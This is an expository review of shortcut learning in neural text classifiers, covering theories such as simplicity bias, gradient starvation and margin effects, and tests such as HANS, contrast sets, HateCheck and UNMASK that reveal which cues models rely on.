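Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, and researchers often credit this simplicity bias for the networks' success on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) examine its drawbacks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy possible from that feature. If positive examples have high values and negative examples have low ones, one piece is enough. If the two labels alternate over five intervals, a pattern they call a 5-slab, the boundary needs four pieces.

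They proved a result for a network with one hidden layer of $k$ units and $d$ input features. One feature was linear, one was a 3-slab and the rest were noise. Both informative features predicted the label perfectly. After training, the weights on them were, with high probability,

$$|w_{\text{linear}}| \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad |w_{\text{3-slab}}| = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}\right)$$

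The gap between them grows roughly with $\sqrt{d}$, and the slab weight barely moves from its starting value.

Researchers tested which features a network relied on by shuffling one feature's values among the examples, which breaks its link to the label, and checking whether the network's outputs changed. When the data had one linear feature and 249 slab features, shuffling all 249 slab features made no difference, but shuffling the linear feature reduced the network to guessing. The researchers also stacked handwritten digits on top of photographs, so that a zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. Several standard image networks used only the digit, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4 percent accuracy.

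In their most surprising experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature less predictive than the complex ones. A classifier could reach only 95 percent accuracy using the simple feature, but 100 percent using any one of several 7-slab features. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95 percent on new data from the same distribution. Without the simple feature, the same networks learned the 7-slab features and reached 100 percent. The preference for the simple feature therefore can't be a rational response to the training data, because it lowers accuracy even without a distribution shift.

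All of these datasets were synthetic or made of images. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, 2023) attribute the reliance on constructed data to the lack of a general definition of "feature", and supply one for networks with a single hidden layer. In text, spotting "nobody" in a hypothesis is plainly simpler than comparing two sentences, but it is rarely that clear which feature is simpler. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the link between spurious features and simplicity, which they expect to hold usually, is a hypothesis.

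### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias describes which feature a network learns, and gradient starvation is a proposed reason why it then stops. Training changes the parameters in proportion to the gradient, the slope of the loss. Write the two labels as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and let $f(x)$ be the model's score for a text. The margin $m = y f(x)$ is positive when the prediction is correct and grows with the model's confidence. The cross-entropy loss and the size of its slope are

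$$\ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad |\ell'(m)| = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}$$

The slope of the logistic loss has a magnitude of 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5, about 75 times smaller. Once a model uses one feature to classify an example correctly and confidently, that example has almost no further influence on training, so the model learns little from the example's other features.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined the term for the case where frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, generalised it. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data and $z_j^*$ the trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

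$$\frac{\mathrm{d} z_j^*}{\mathrm{d}(s_i^2)} < 0$$

Making one feature stronger can leave a network less responsive to another. This has been proved for a linearised network with two slightly coupled features of unequal strength, where strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's response to the weaker one.

Their simplest demonstration used points on a plane, arranged in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just fit between the classes. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, the usual forms of regularisation and a different optimiser did not change this.

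Their remedy, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2} f(x)^2$ for each example, which stops the scores from growing so large that the slope vanishes. They tested it on recognising blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. Only 0.85 percent of the training pictures show blond men. Worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4 to 83.2 percent, while average accuracy fell from 94.6 to 91.6 percent.

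Another of their experiments, on Colored MNIST, is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks. A digit's shape predicts a deliberately noisy label 75 percent of the time, and its colour predicts it 80 or 90 percent of the time. On test data with the colours reversed, ordinary training scored 23.7 percent and spectral decoupling scored 68.4 percent. But colour was the better predictor in training, as the app line was for the airline, so even a learner without starvation would have relied on colour. Pezeshki and colleagues also tuned the methods on the reversed test data, and they say the results should be read only as a test of what the penalty can do.

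Neither experiment involved text. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) later measured gradients on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. Mentions of demographic groups correlate with the label in this dataset. For an ordinary classifier, the gradient from the majority examples, where the correlation predicted the correct label, quickly vanished. The gradient from the minority examples started high and eventually faded as well.

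The minority examples are a problem for this explanation because they should push the model towards the core feature. Suppose a shortcut gives 950 out of 1,000 examples a margin of 5 and the other 50 a margin of −5. The 950 together contribute a slope of about 6 to the loss and the 50 contribute about 50, so almost 90 percent of the remaining pressure on the model comes from texts on which the shortcut fails. But the model can also memorise these texts, as BERT apparently did with the rare negation examples in MultiNLI. The other two explanations concern why memorising them is easier than learning the core feature.

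### Geometric and statistical skews

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, designed tasks that rule out the usual explanations for why classifiers rely on shortcuts. In these tasks, the core features predict the label perfectly, a linear boundary is enough to use them, and the shortcut is right only some of the time. Simplicity bias in the sense of Shah and colleagues can therefore explain little of the reliance on the shortcut.

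Nagarajan and colleagues analyse the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weight norm $\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert$ (the square root of the sum of squared weights) of all linear classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1. If a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches this solution as training continues indefinitely. In the simplest case, with one core feature equal to $y$ and one shortcut equal to $\pm 1$, the max-margin classifier gives the shortcut zero weight, however often it agrees with the label. A spurious correlation alone is therefore not enough to cause failure, but they found two further conditions that are sufficient.

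The geometric skew arises because larger real datasets contain more awkward examples, so separating them by core features takes larger weights. Let $\mathbf{w}_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest core-feature weights that separate the whole dataset and $\mathbf{w}_{\text{min}}$ the smallest that separate just the minority on which the shortcut fails. The minority is small, so $\mathbf{w}_{\text{min}}$ is much smaller. It is then cheaper to use the shortcut for the majority and $\mathbf{w}_{\text{min}}$ for the exceptions than to pay for $\mathbf{w}_{\text{all}}$. With $r = \lVert\mathbf{w}_{\text{min}}\rVert / \lVert\mathbf{w}_{\text{all}}\rVert$, the weight on the shortcut satisfies

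$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{shortcut}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

If $r$ is 0.04, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify one with a margin of 1. If $r$ is 0.8, the weight is at most 0.25. In an experiment on handwritten digits with an added shortcut, the max-margin classifier's accuracy under reversal fell steadily as the training correlation grew stronger.

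The statistical skew comes from stopping at a finite time. At the start of training all examples have similar slopes, so the first update follows the average. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a proportion $p$ of the examples, the update pushes its weight by $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$, which is 0.9 for $p = 0.95$. Later updates could undo this, but by then the slopes have shrunk. For data without a geometric skew, Nagarajan and colleagues show that after training time $t$

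$$\frac{\text{contribution of the shortcut}}{\text{contribution of the core features}} \le O\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln t}\right)$$

with a lower bound that also shrinks like $1/\ln t$. The numerator is the shortcut's log odds, 2.94 in the airline example. At that rate, halving the shortcut's relative influence means squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

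To isolate this effect in neural networks, they made two copies of every image in a dataset, one with the shortcut agreeing with the label and one with it disagreeing. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the geometry stays the same. Networks trained on the duplicated data were still more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut, for handwritten digits and photographs. The main experiments on both skews used images.

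### The margin account

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, put the blame on the max-margin solution itself. Their inputs have the form

$$\mathbf{x} = [\,B z,\; y,\; \boldsymbol{\delta}\,]$$

where $z$ is a shortcut that matches the label $y$ in 90 percent of the training examples, $B$ makes it larger than the core feature, and $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is random noise. With $B = 10$, 300 features and 1,000 examples, a linear model reached 100 percent accuracy in training. When the shortcut matched only 10 percent of the time, the model scored below 40 percent, even after 50,000 passes through the data. The training loss was about $10^{-9}$, so the model had not got stuck on the way to a good fit.

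A rough calculation shows why small weights favour the shortcut. Suppose $B = 10$ and there are 20 exceptions and 2,000 noise features. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives the majority the same margin, but it gives the exceptions a margin of −1. Each exception has its own random pattern of noise, and adding 0.001 times that pattern to the weights (with the sign of its label) raises its margin by about 2. The patterns barely overlap, so the 20 corrections together have a norm of about 0.2 and barely change the margins of other examples. The total norm of the weights is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.22$, much less than 1. This classifier fits every training example but misclassifies almost every new exception, because its corrections fit only the noise in the training exceptions.

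Puli and colleagues prove more generally that if the exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, there are enough noise features and $B$ is large enough, the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature and does worse than chance on new exceptions. This can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than training examples. They argue that simplicity bias cannot explain the result because both features are linear. They also argue that the theory of gradient starvation relies on an assumption that this dataset violates.

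They propose aiming for equal margins instead. A classifier that uses a perfect core feature can give every example the same margin, whereas one that uses a shortcut produces larger margins where the shortcut is right. In their linear setting, with fewer features than examples, only the classifier that uses the core feature alone has equal positive margins on all examples. They therefore tested losses that rise again once a margin gets too large. One of these is spectral decoupling, which Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed based on a different explanation.

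They tested this remedy on text using CivilComments. When models were tuned with demographic annotations on the validation data, worst-group accuracy was 60.1 percent with ordinary training and between 67.8 and 69.9 percent with the four margin-controlling losses. Without the annotations, it was 60.7 percent with ordinary training and 65.6 to 67.8 percent with the new losses. The gain shows that controlling margins helps with a text classifier, but it doesn't show that the theory describes the classifier. The theory assumes that some property of a comment predicts its label perfectly, which is doubtful because readers often disagree about what counts as toxic.

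### Underspecification

All of these explanations assume that several solutions fit the training data and address which one training favours. D'Amour and colleagues instead ask how firmly training determines that choice. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors with about the same loss on held-out data from the training distribution. Similarly, a system with more unknowns than equations does not determine which of its solutions is the right one. If the shortcut and the core feature agree in nearly every training example, the data contain almost nothing to distinguish a model that uses one from a model that uses the other.

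The choice may then depend on seemingly unimportant details, such as the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in such details, then used stress tests to check behaviour that the held-out score does not measure. In computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, models with equivalent held-out scores behaved differently in these tests. Even changing only the seed could produce models that relied on different shortcuts.

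This variation helps to tell the two reasons apart. If relying on the shortcut is optimal, as with the app line, every well-trained model should have the same defect, so differences in how models fail suggest that the data did not determine which feature to use. But a shared defect does not show that the shortcut is optimal, because a strong bias in training can also produce one. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, networks with different architectures and optimisers all relied on the simple feature, although better features were available.

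### Generative and discriminative classifiers

If the trouble is that a classifier can stop learning once a shortcut predicts the label, one remedy is to give it a harder job. Most of the classifiers discussed so far are discriminative, which means that they model $P(Y \mid X)$ directly. A generative classifier models $P(X, Y)$, usually by learning what texts with each label look like, and then applies Bayes' rule. Naive Bayes is one, with a very crude model of text. A modern version trains a language model with the label placed in front of each text. To classify a new text of $n$ tokens, it computes

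$$\log P(x \mid y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, y)$$

once for each label and picks the label under which the text is most probable. According to Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, early theory for simple linear models found that generative classifiers need fewer examples but end up with a higher error when data are plentiful.

Li, Kumar and Pathak argue that generative classifiers are also less prone to shortcuts, because a model that has to predict every word cannot rely only on the one that gives away the label. In their gradient measurements on CivilComments, the generative model's gradients did not fade and were similar for majority and minority examples. Its accuracy on the worst group was 61.4 percent, against 53.3 percent for an ordinary discriminative model and 35.7 percent for a discriminative model with the same architecture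 as the generative one. Its average accuracy was much lower, at 79.8 percent against 90.6 and 91.4 percent for the two discriminative models. Generative classifiers also had the best accuracy under shift on four image datasets.

They found that the generative advantage depended on how much the core feature varied, using an artificial dataset with one core feature, one shortcut and many noise features. When the core feature varied little around its typical value for each label, a classic generative method (linear discriminant analysis) put almost no weight on the shortcut after 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. When they made the core feature four times as variable, so that its sign alone would give the wrong label about 5 percent of the time, the generative method did consistently worse than logistic regression, with and without a distribution shift.

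Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They object that linear discriminant analysis has an unfair advantage on artificial data that match its assumptions. In their artificial test, they used the same procedure to train two small neural networks of nearly equal size (17,410 parameters for the discriminative one and 18,440 for the generative one). The discriminative network did better overall and on the worst group at every amount of data. As they added noise features, the generative network fell to near-random accuracy, since it has to model the noise too. They reverse the argument of Li, Kumar and Pathak, saying that a model that has to describe everything about the texts with a given label will include the shortcut in its description.

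In the text experiment, a language model rewrote film reviews from SST-2 in either Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English, with the style matching the sentiment in up to 90 percent of the training examples. At 90 percent, worst-group accuracy was about 27 percent for BERT and near zero for a generative GPT-2. The reported overall accuracy was about 90 percent for both, which is hard to reconcile with a test set in which styles are assigned at random. If the four groups, one for each combination of style and sentiment, were equally large, zero accuracy in one would limit overall accuracy to 75 percent.

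Both teams also used CivilComments, where their results conflict directly:

| Experiment | Classifier | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, same architecture | Discriminative | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| | Generative, label first | 79.8 | 61.4 |
| | Predicts text, then label | 91.7 | 35.4 |
| Kasa and colleagues, large, not pretrained | Discriminative (BERT) | 91.9 | 42.2 |
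| | Generative, label first (GPT-2) | 90.0 | 36.7 |
| | Predicts text, then label (GPT-2) | 92.1 | 54.0 |
| Kasa and colleagues, pretrained | Discriminative (BERT) | 93.0 | 44.8 |
| | Generative, label first (GPT-2) | 88.3 | 32.8 |
| | Predicts text, then label (GPT-2) | 92.5 | 40.6 |

Models that predict the text and then the label learn about the whole text, but they classify in one step, as a discriminative model does. Li and colleagues found that learning about the whole text in this way made no difference, and took this as evidence that the benefit comes from modelling the text given the label. When Kasa and colleagues trained models without pretraining, this approach gave the best worst-group result of the three for medium and large models, but the smallest models scored only 3.8 percent, against 38.1 percent for BERT.

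Part of the conflict may come from how readily each model labels a comment toxic. Most comments in the dataset are non-toxic, and each group combines a label with a demographic identity, so a model that rarely predicts "toxic" will do badly on some toxic group whether or not it uses the identity. Kasa and colleagues' smallest generative model had an average accuracy of 88.6 percent and a worst-group accuracy of zero. Its weighted F1 of 0.833 is what a model would get by labelling every comment non-toxic, so the zero probably doesn't show whether it relied on demographic shortcuts. Li, Kumar and Pathak chose their models by class-balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight, while Kasa and colleagues chose by weighted F1, which gives the common label more weight. Kasa and colleagues also used a single random seed for their text experiments, which is risky if D'Amour and colleagues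 are right about how much seeds matter. A fairer comparison would set all the models to flag the same share of comments as toxic and repeat the training with several seeds.

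## Tests that reveal what a classifier relies on

In the airline example without sarcasm, where the wording always matches the label, a classifier that relies on the line added by the app still scores 95 percent on a held-out test. To detect this reliance, a tester needs reviews in which the line and the wording indicate different labels. If such reviews make up half of a new test set, a classifier that relies on the wording still gets everything right, while one that relies on the line gets that half wrong and the half where they agree right. Its average is 50 percent, the same as guessing, so the tester has to score the two halves separately.

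Unlike one-sentence baselines, tests with conflicting examples can show whether a particular trained classifier depends on a cue.

### HANS and its three heuristics

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tests whether natural language inference models trained on MNLI rely on three suspected heuristics. The lexical overlap heuristic treats a hypothesis as entailed if all its words appear in the premise. The subsequence heuristic requires the words to form an unbroken stretch of the premise, and the constituent heuristic requires that stretch to be a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause.

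Training on MNLI does little to discourage these rules. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, out of 392,702. About half of the 261 have a negation only in the premise, such as the premise "I don't care" with the hypothesis "I care", so a model could handle them by adding a rule about negation and keeping the overlap rule.

Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. In half of the pairs the heuristic gives the right answer, and in the other half it wrongly predicts entailment. BERT scored 84 percent on MNLI. Its accuracy on HANS, where guessing would give 50 percent, depended almost entirely on whether the heuristic was right:

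| Heuristic | Premise and hypothesis where it fails | Heuristic right | Heuristic wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

The six figures average 55 percent, which on its own would look like guessing. BERT did somewhat better than a model that ignores word order, which scored 1 to 3 percent where the heuristics fail. But BERT got none of the pairs right when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

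### The same training with different results

The score of zero on swapped subjects and objects was partly due to chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the classifier on top of BERT. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on held-out MNLI examples, but between 5 and 55 percent on the HANS pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer. On swapped subjects and objects, they scored between 0 and 66 percent, with an average of 19.

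*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among these models. The more successful ones used syntactic features, while the others behaved much like word counters. It also cites Juneja and colleagues' finding that the two groups occupy separate low-loss regions of parameter space. This fits the idea of underspecification, since the training data did not determine which kind of model would result.

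Some failures hardly varied, however. When the premise was in the passive, as in "The senators were helped by the managers" with the hypothesis "The senators helped the managers", even the best of the 100 models scored only 4 percent. Accuracy on the subsequence pairs never rose above 14 percent. The data and the training procedure together apparently led the models to fail consistently on these constructions. A single model's score can't show whether a failure varies between training runs, so McCoy and colleagues recommend testing several runs before drawing conclusions about an architecture.

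### Edits that change the label

HANS sentences are artificial, and a tester has to guess the shortcut before writing a template for it. Another approach is to edit real texts, changing just enough of each one to reverse its label. Accidental cues that the editor leaves in place then appear with the opposite label.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to turn negative film reviews into positive ones, or positive ones into negative ones, without unnecessary changes. Some workers replaced adjectives or altered the star rating. Others made praise sarcastic by putting quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic". The accuracy of a small recurrent network trained on the original reviews fell from 79.3 percent on the originals to 55.7 percent on the edited ones.

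A reversed correlation explains such a drop better than harder reviews do, because it also explains the result of the reverse experiment. The same kind of network trained on the edited reviews scored 89.1 percent on edited reviews and 62.5 percent on originals. If the edited reviews were simply harder, this second network should have scored higher on the originals. If most original reviews that mention "horror" are complaints, most of them become praise after editing but still contain the word, so each network learns a cue that misleads it on the other set. The editors may also have introduced cues of their own, which would help explain the 89.1 percent.

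BERT did better on the edited reviews, but not on edited sentence pairs. When workers rewrote SNLI premises to change the label and left the hypotheses unchanged, BERT's accuracy fell by more than 30 points. Kaushik and colleagues also used the edits as training data to repair classifiers, which raises separate questions.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts edit test examples to make contrast sets. A contrast set is a group of small variations on one test example, most of which have a different label from the original. The experts, usually the people who had made the dataset, wrote the variations without consulting a model, so that the sets would not be tailored to one model's weaknesses. They covered ten datasets and, for most of them, needed one to three minutes per example.

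They also introduced a stricter score, called consistency, which counts a contrast set as correct only if the model gets the original and every variation right. For the datasets closest to ordinary text classification, the results were:

| Dataset and task | Model | Original | Edited | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, film reviews | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM, for or against a claim | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
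| BoolQ, yes/no questions about a passage | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |

BERT's errors on the IMDb contrast sets were probably nearly all cases in which the edit failed to change its prediction. Each set has one original review and one edited version with the opposite label. If BERT's accuracy of 93.8 percent also holds for the originals that the experts edited, consistency could have been anywhere from 78 to 84 percent, depending on how often BERT got both versions of a review wrong. The actual figure is at the bottom of that range, so BERT almost never got both wrong. When it made an error, it therefore nearly always got exactly one version right, which means it gave both the same label.

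Gardner and colleagues also tested themselves, each answering only examples that others had written. Their accuracy was 94.3 percent on the original film reviews and 93.9 percent on the edited ones. On Quoref, a reading comprehension dataset, their score fell from 95.2 to 88.4 and the model's fell from 70.5 to 55.4, so some of the model's drop there is probably because the edited questions were harder.

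### Functional checks

When a classifier has a practical job, testers may care less about a particular shortcut than about whether it can do everything the job requires. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach to hate speech classifiers, with 29 functional tests based on earlier research and interviews with people who work on online hate. Each test isolates one ability. Some use hateful posts, for example with deliberate misspellings. Others use harmless posts that share words with hateful ones, such as posts that use a slur its targets have reclaimed or that quote abuse to condemn it.

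Fine-tuned BERT models and Perspective, a commercial service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, tended to flag the posts that condemned abuse. This suggests that they relied on the abusive words and gave too little weight to how the writer used them. Separating the results by ability is useful because two classifiers with the same overall accuracy can need different fixes. But the test posts are short and mostly made from templates, so a classifier that does well on them may still fail on longer or less direct posts.

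Contrast sets have the same limitation. Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can show that a model gets the task wrong near a given example, but can't confirm that the model gets it right, because nobody can write every possible variation of the example.

### What a failed test shows

A classifier that fails a test item isn't necessarily relying on a shortcut. It may never have learned the construction in the sentence, or the item may be faulty. Ruling out each of these explanations requires a different control.

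Faulty items are the easiest problem to find, since people can check for them by labeling the items without seeing the intended answers. Linguists agreed with the HANS labels 97 percent of the time, and crowd workers 76 percent. Crowd workers reach about 92 percent on MNLI, so HANS is harder for people too. But the crowd workers' errors were balanced, with 75 percent accuracy on entailed pairs and 77 percent on the others, whereas BERT's errors were almost all on pairs that were not entailed. Standard test sets need this check as well. All 100 BERT models trained with different seeds got the same 526 MNLI examples wrong. In one of these examples, the hypothesis attributes a figure to a report that the premise never mentions, yet the official label is entailment.

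A test can check whether errors come from an unfamiliar construction by keeping the construction the same and varying only whether the shortcut gives the right answer. HANS does this with passives. BERT correctly accepted every pair like "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", but it also accepted every pair in which the hypothesis reversed who did what. McCoy and colleagues also used only verbs that occurred at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant grammatical patterns.

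A model that responds to every unfamiliar passive with "entailment" would still produce the same results as one that follows lexical overlap. A third kind of item, with a passive premise and a hypothesis that contains a new word, would separate them. For example, "The senators were helped by the managers" could be followed by "The senators helped the lawyers". A model that relies on overlap should reject this hypothesis because "lawyers" is not in the premise, while a model that always accepts passives should still accept it. HANS has no such items, because all its hypotheses use only words from the premise. The strongest evidence for a shortcut is therefore a prediction that changes when the tester removes the cue and keeps everything else, including the correct label, as similar as possible.

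Retraining tests whether the model can do the task at all. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples built from the HANS templates to the training data, and BERT then scored about 100 percent on HANS. BERT can therefore represent the sentences, but the result doesn't show whether it first failed because it relied on a shortcut or because the constructions were unfamiliar, since extra examples would help in either case. Extra examples can also teach a new shortcut. When the added examples included passives with only one of the two labels, BERT got every passive with the other label wrong, apparently because it had learned to judge passives by their form.

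### Removing the suspected shortcut

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both the search for shortcuts and the test by removal. Ravuru and Srivastava applied its three main steps to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI.

A language model first generates superficial patterns, such as "the hypothesis contains a negation word", from training examples without their labels. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. On MNLI, this produced 625 candidates, of which 172 remained after faulty and duplicate ones were removed.

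The program then checks which patterns are correlated with a label, using the odds ratio. For a pattern $b$ and a label $y$, this is the odds of the label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent:

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{P(y \mid b)\,/\,(1 - P(y \mid b))}{P(y \mid \text{not } b)\,/\,(1 - P(y \mid \text{not } b))}$$

A pattern must pass a significance test on two different parts of the data, which guards against coincidences when there are hundreds of candidates. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten highest-scoring patterns.

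So far this concerns only the dataset. To find out whether a classifier uses a pattern, GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove it while preserving the correct label. The program runs the line of code again to confirm that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the label still fits. The effect is the average change in the classifier's probability for the linked label between each original text $x_j$ and its edited version $x_j'$:

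$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[p(y \mid x_j') - p(y \mid x_j)\right]$$

A pattern counts as a confirmed shortcut if this probability falls by more than 3 percentage points and the fall is statistically significant. The test confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same verdicts for all three random seeds. Six of the ten show the range of results:

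| Pattern | Linked label | Odds ratio | Change in points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| More than half of the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT only |
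| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

Stronger correlations did not reliably have larger effects. The pattern with the largest odds ratio was the only one that the test confirmed for neither model. Sharing more than two words had the largest effect, although only 39 percent of the pairs with this property are entailed, compared with a third of all pairs. The overlap results also support reading HANS as evidence of a shortcut, because this test uses ordinary MNLI pairs and changes the cue itself. RoBERTa still relied on overlap to some extent, even though its overall accuracy on HANS was 74.5 percent, compared with about 52 percent for BERT.

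The failure to confirm the last pattern may be weak evidence about the models. Its average effect of 7.4 points is well above the threshold and close to that of negation words, so the pattern presumably failed the significance test. Only 1 percent of contradictions contain it, which leaves few texts to edit.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tested BERT on film reviews from SST-2 and IMDb. The most strongly correlated patterns were lists of words such as "excellent" and "awful". Of the 13 with enough examples to test, none was a confirmed shortcut, and removing them changed the probability by less than 1 point on average. They take this as a sign that the method works, since such words do express sentiment. However, an edit that removes "excellent" and keeps the review positive will usually put other praise in its place. Even a naive Bayes classifier would hardly change its prediction if "superb"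 replaced "excellent". The result therefore shows that BERT does not depend on those particular words, but not whether it does more than add up positive and negative ones.

Other limits apply to all the tasks. When several patterns occur in the same text, GPT-4o removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper bound on what each contributes. This probably affects the three overlap patterns on the list, which often occur together. Editing can also change a text's correct label, as it did in 6 of the 100 edited texts that were audited. The method can't find shortcuts that don't fit in a line of code, such as a writer's general style.

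### Language models that classify from a prompt

Most of these results describe classifiers fine-tuned from BERT (2018) or RoBERTa (2019), so they are weak evidence about large language models that classify from a prompt. Repeating the old tests on newer models would not fully show what they rely on, because HANS and its templates have been public since 2019 and may be in the models' training data. Testers need new items, and they have to consider shortcuts in the instructions as well as in the texts.

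*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies whether language models link a prompt's grammatical structure to its subject area. It describes structure as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, noun, verb. In its opening example, a model that correctly answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" also answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has a similar structure but no meaning.

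For a controlled test, they fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on about 21,600 facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work, had its own sentence structure. The sentences themselves only stated that two things were associated, so their wording gave no hint of the subject. They then tested the models on facts in the usual structure for their type (in-domain) and in a structure that belonged to another type (cross-domain). The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, gave these proportions of expected answers:

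| Version of the prompt | In-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording from training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With the exact wording, the model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.92 and 0.51, and the one with 1 billion scored 0.93 and 0.42, so a larger model did not solve the problem. In-domain, replacing words with their antonyms made no difference, even though it changed the meaning of the sentence. Structure alone was not enough, since random words in the right order rarely produced the expected answer. The experiment shows that language models can learn this shortcut from data in which structure and subject go together perfectly, but ordinary training data are more varied.

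To look for the same shortcut in existing models, Shaib and colleagues used prompts for two classification tasks, the sentiment of tweets (Sentiment140) and natural language inference (E-SNLI). They did not know which structures each model had seen in training, so they called a prompt template in-domain for a given text if the model answered correctly with it, and cross-domain if it did not. Then they replaced words in the templates with synonyms and measured accuracy again:

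| Model | Sentiment, in-domain | Sentiment, cross-domain | Inference, in-domain | Inference, cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

These drops are much weaker evidence than the controlled test. A template that led to a wrong answer will often do so again when synonyms are swapped in, whatever caused the first error. The comparison therefore shows that three of the models are sensitive to a prompt's wording, but not necessarily that they link structure to subject. The sentiment figures also seem to come from very few prompts, because all of Llama's in-domain scores across the versions are multiples of one sixth. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama speculative, since only OLMo-2 is known to have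 been trained on these datasets. They did not test reasoning models.

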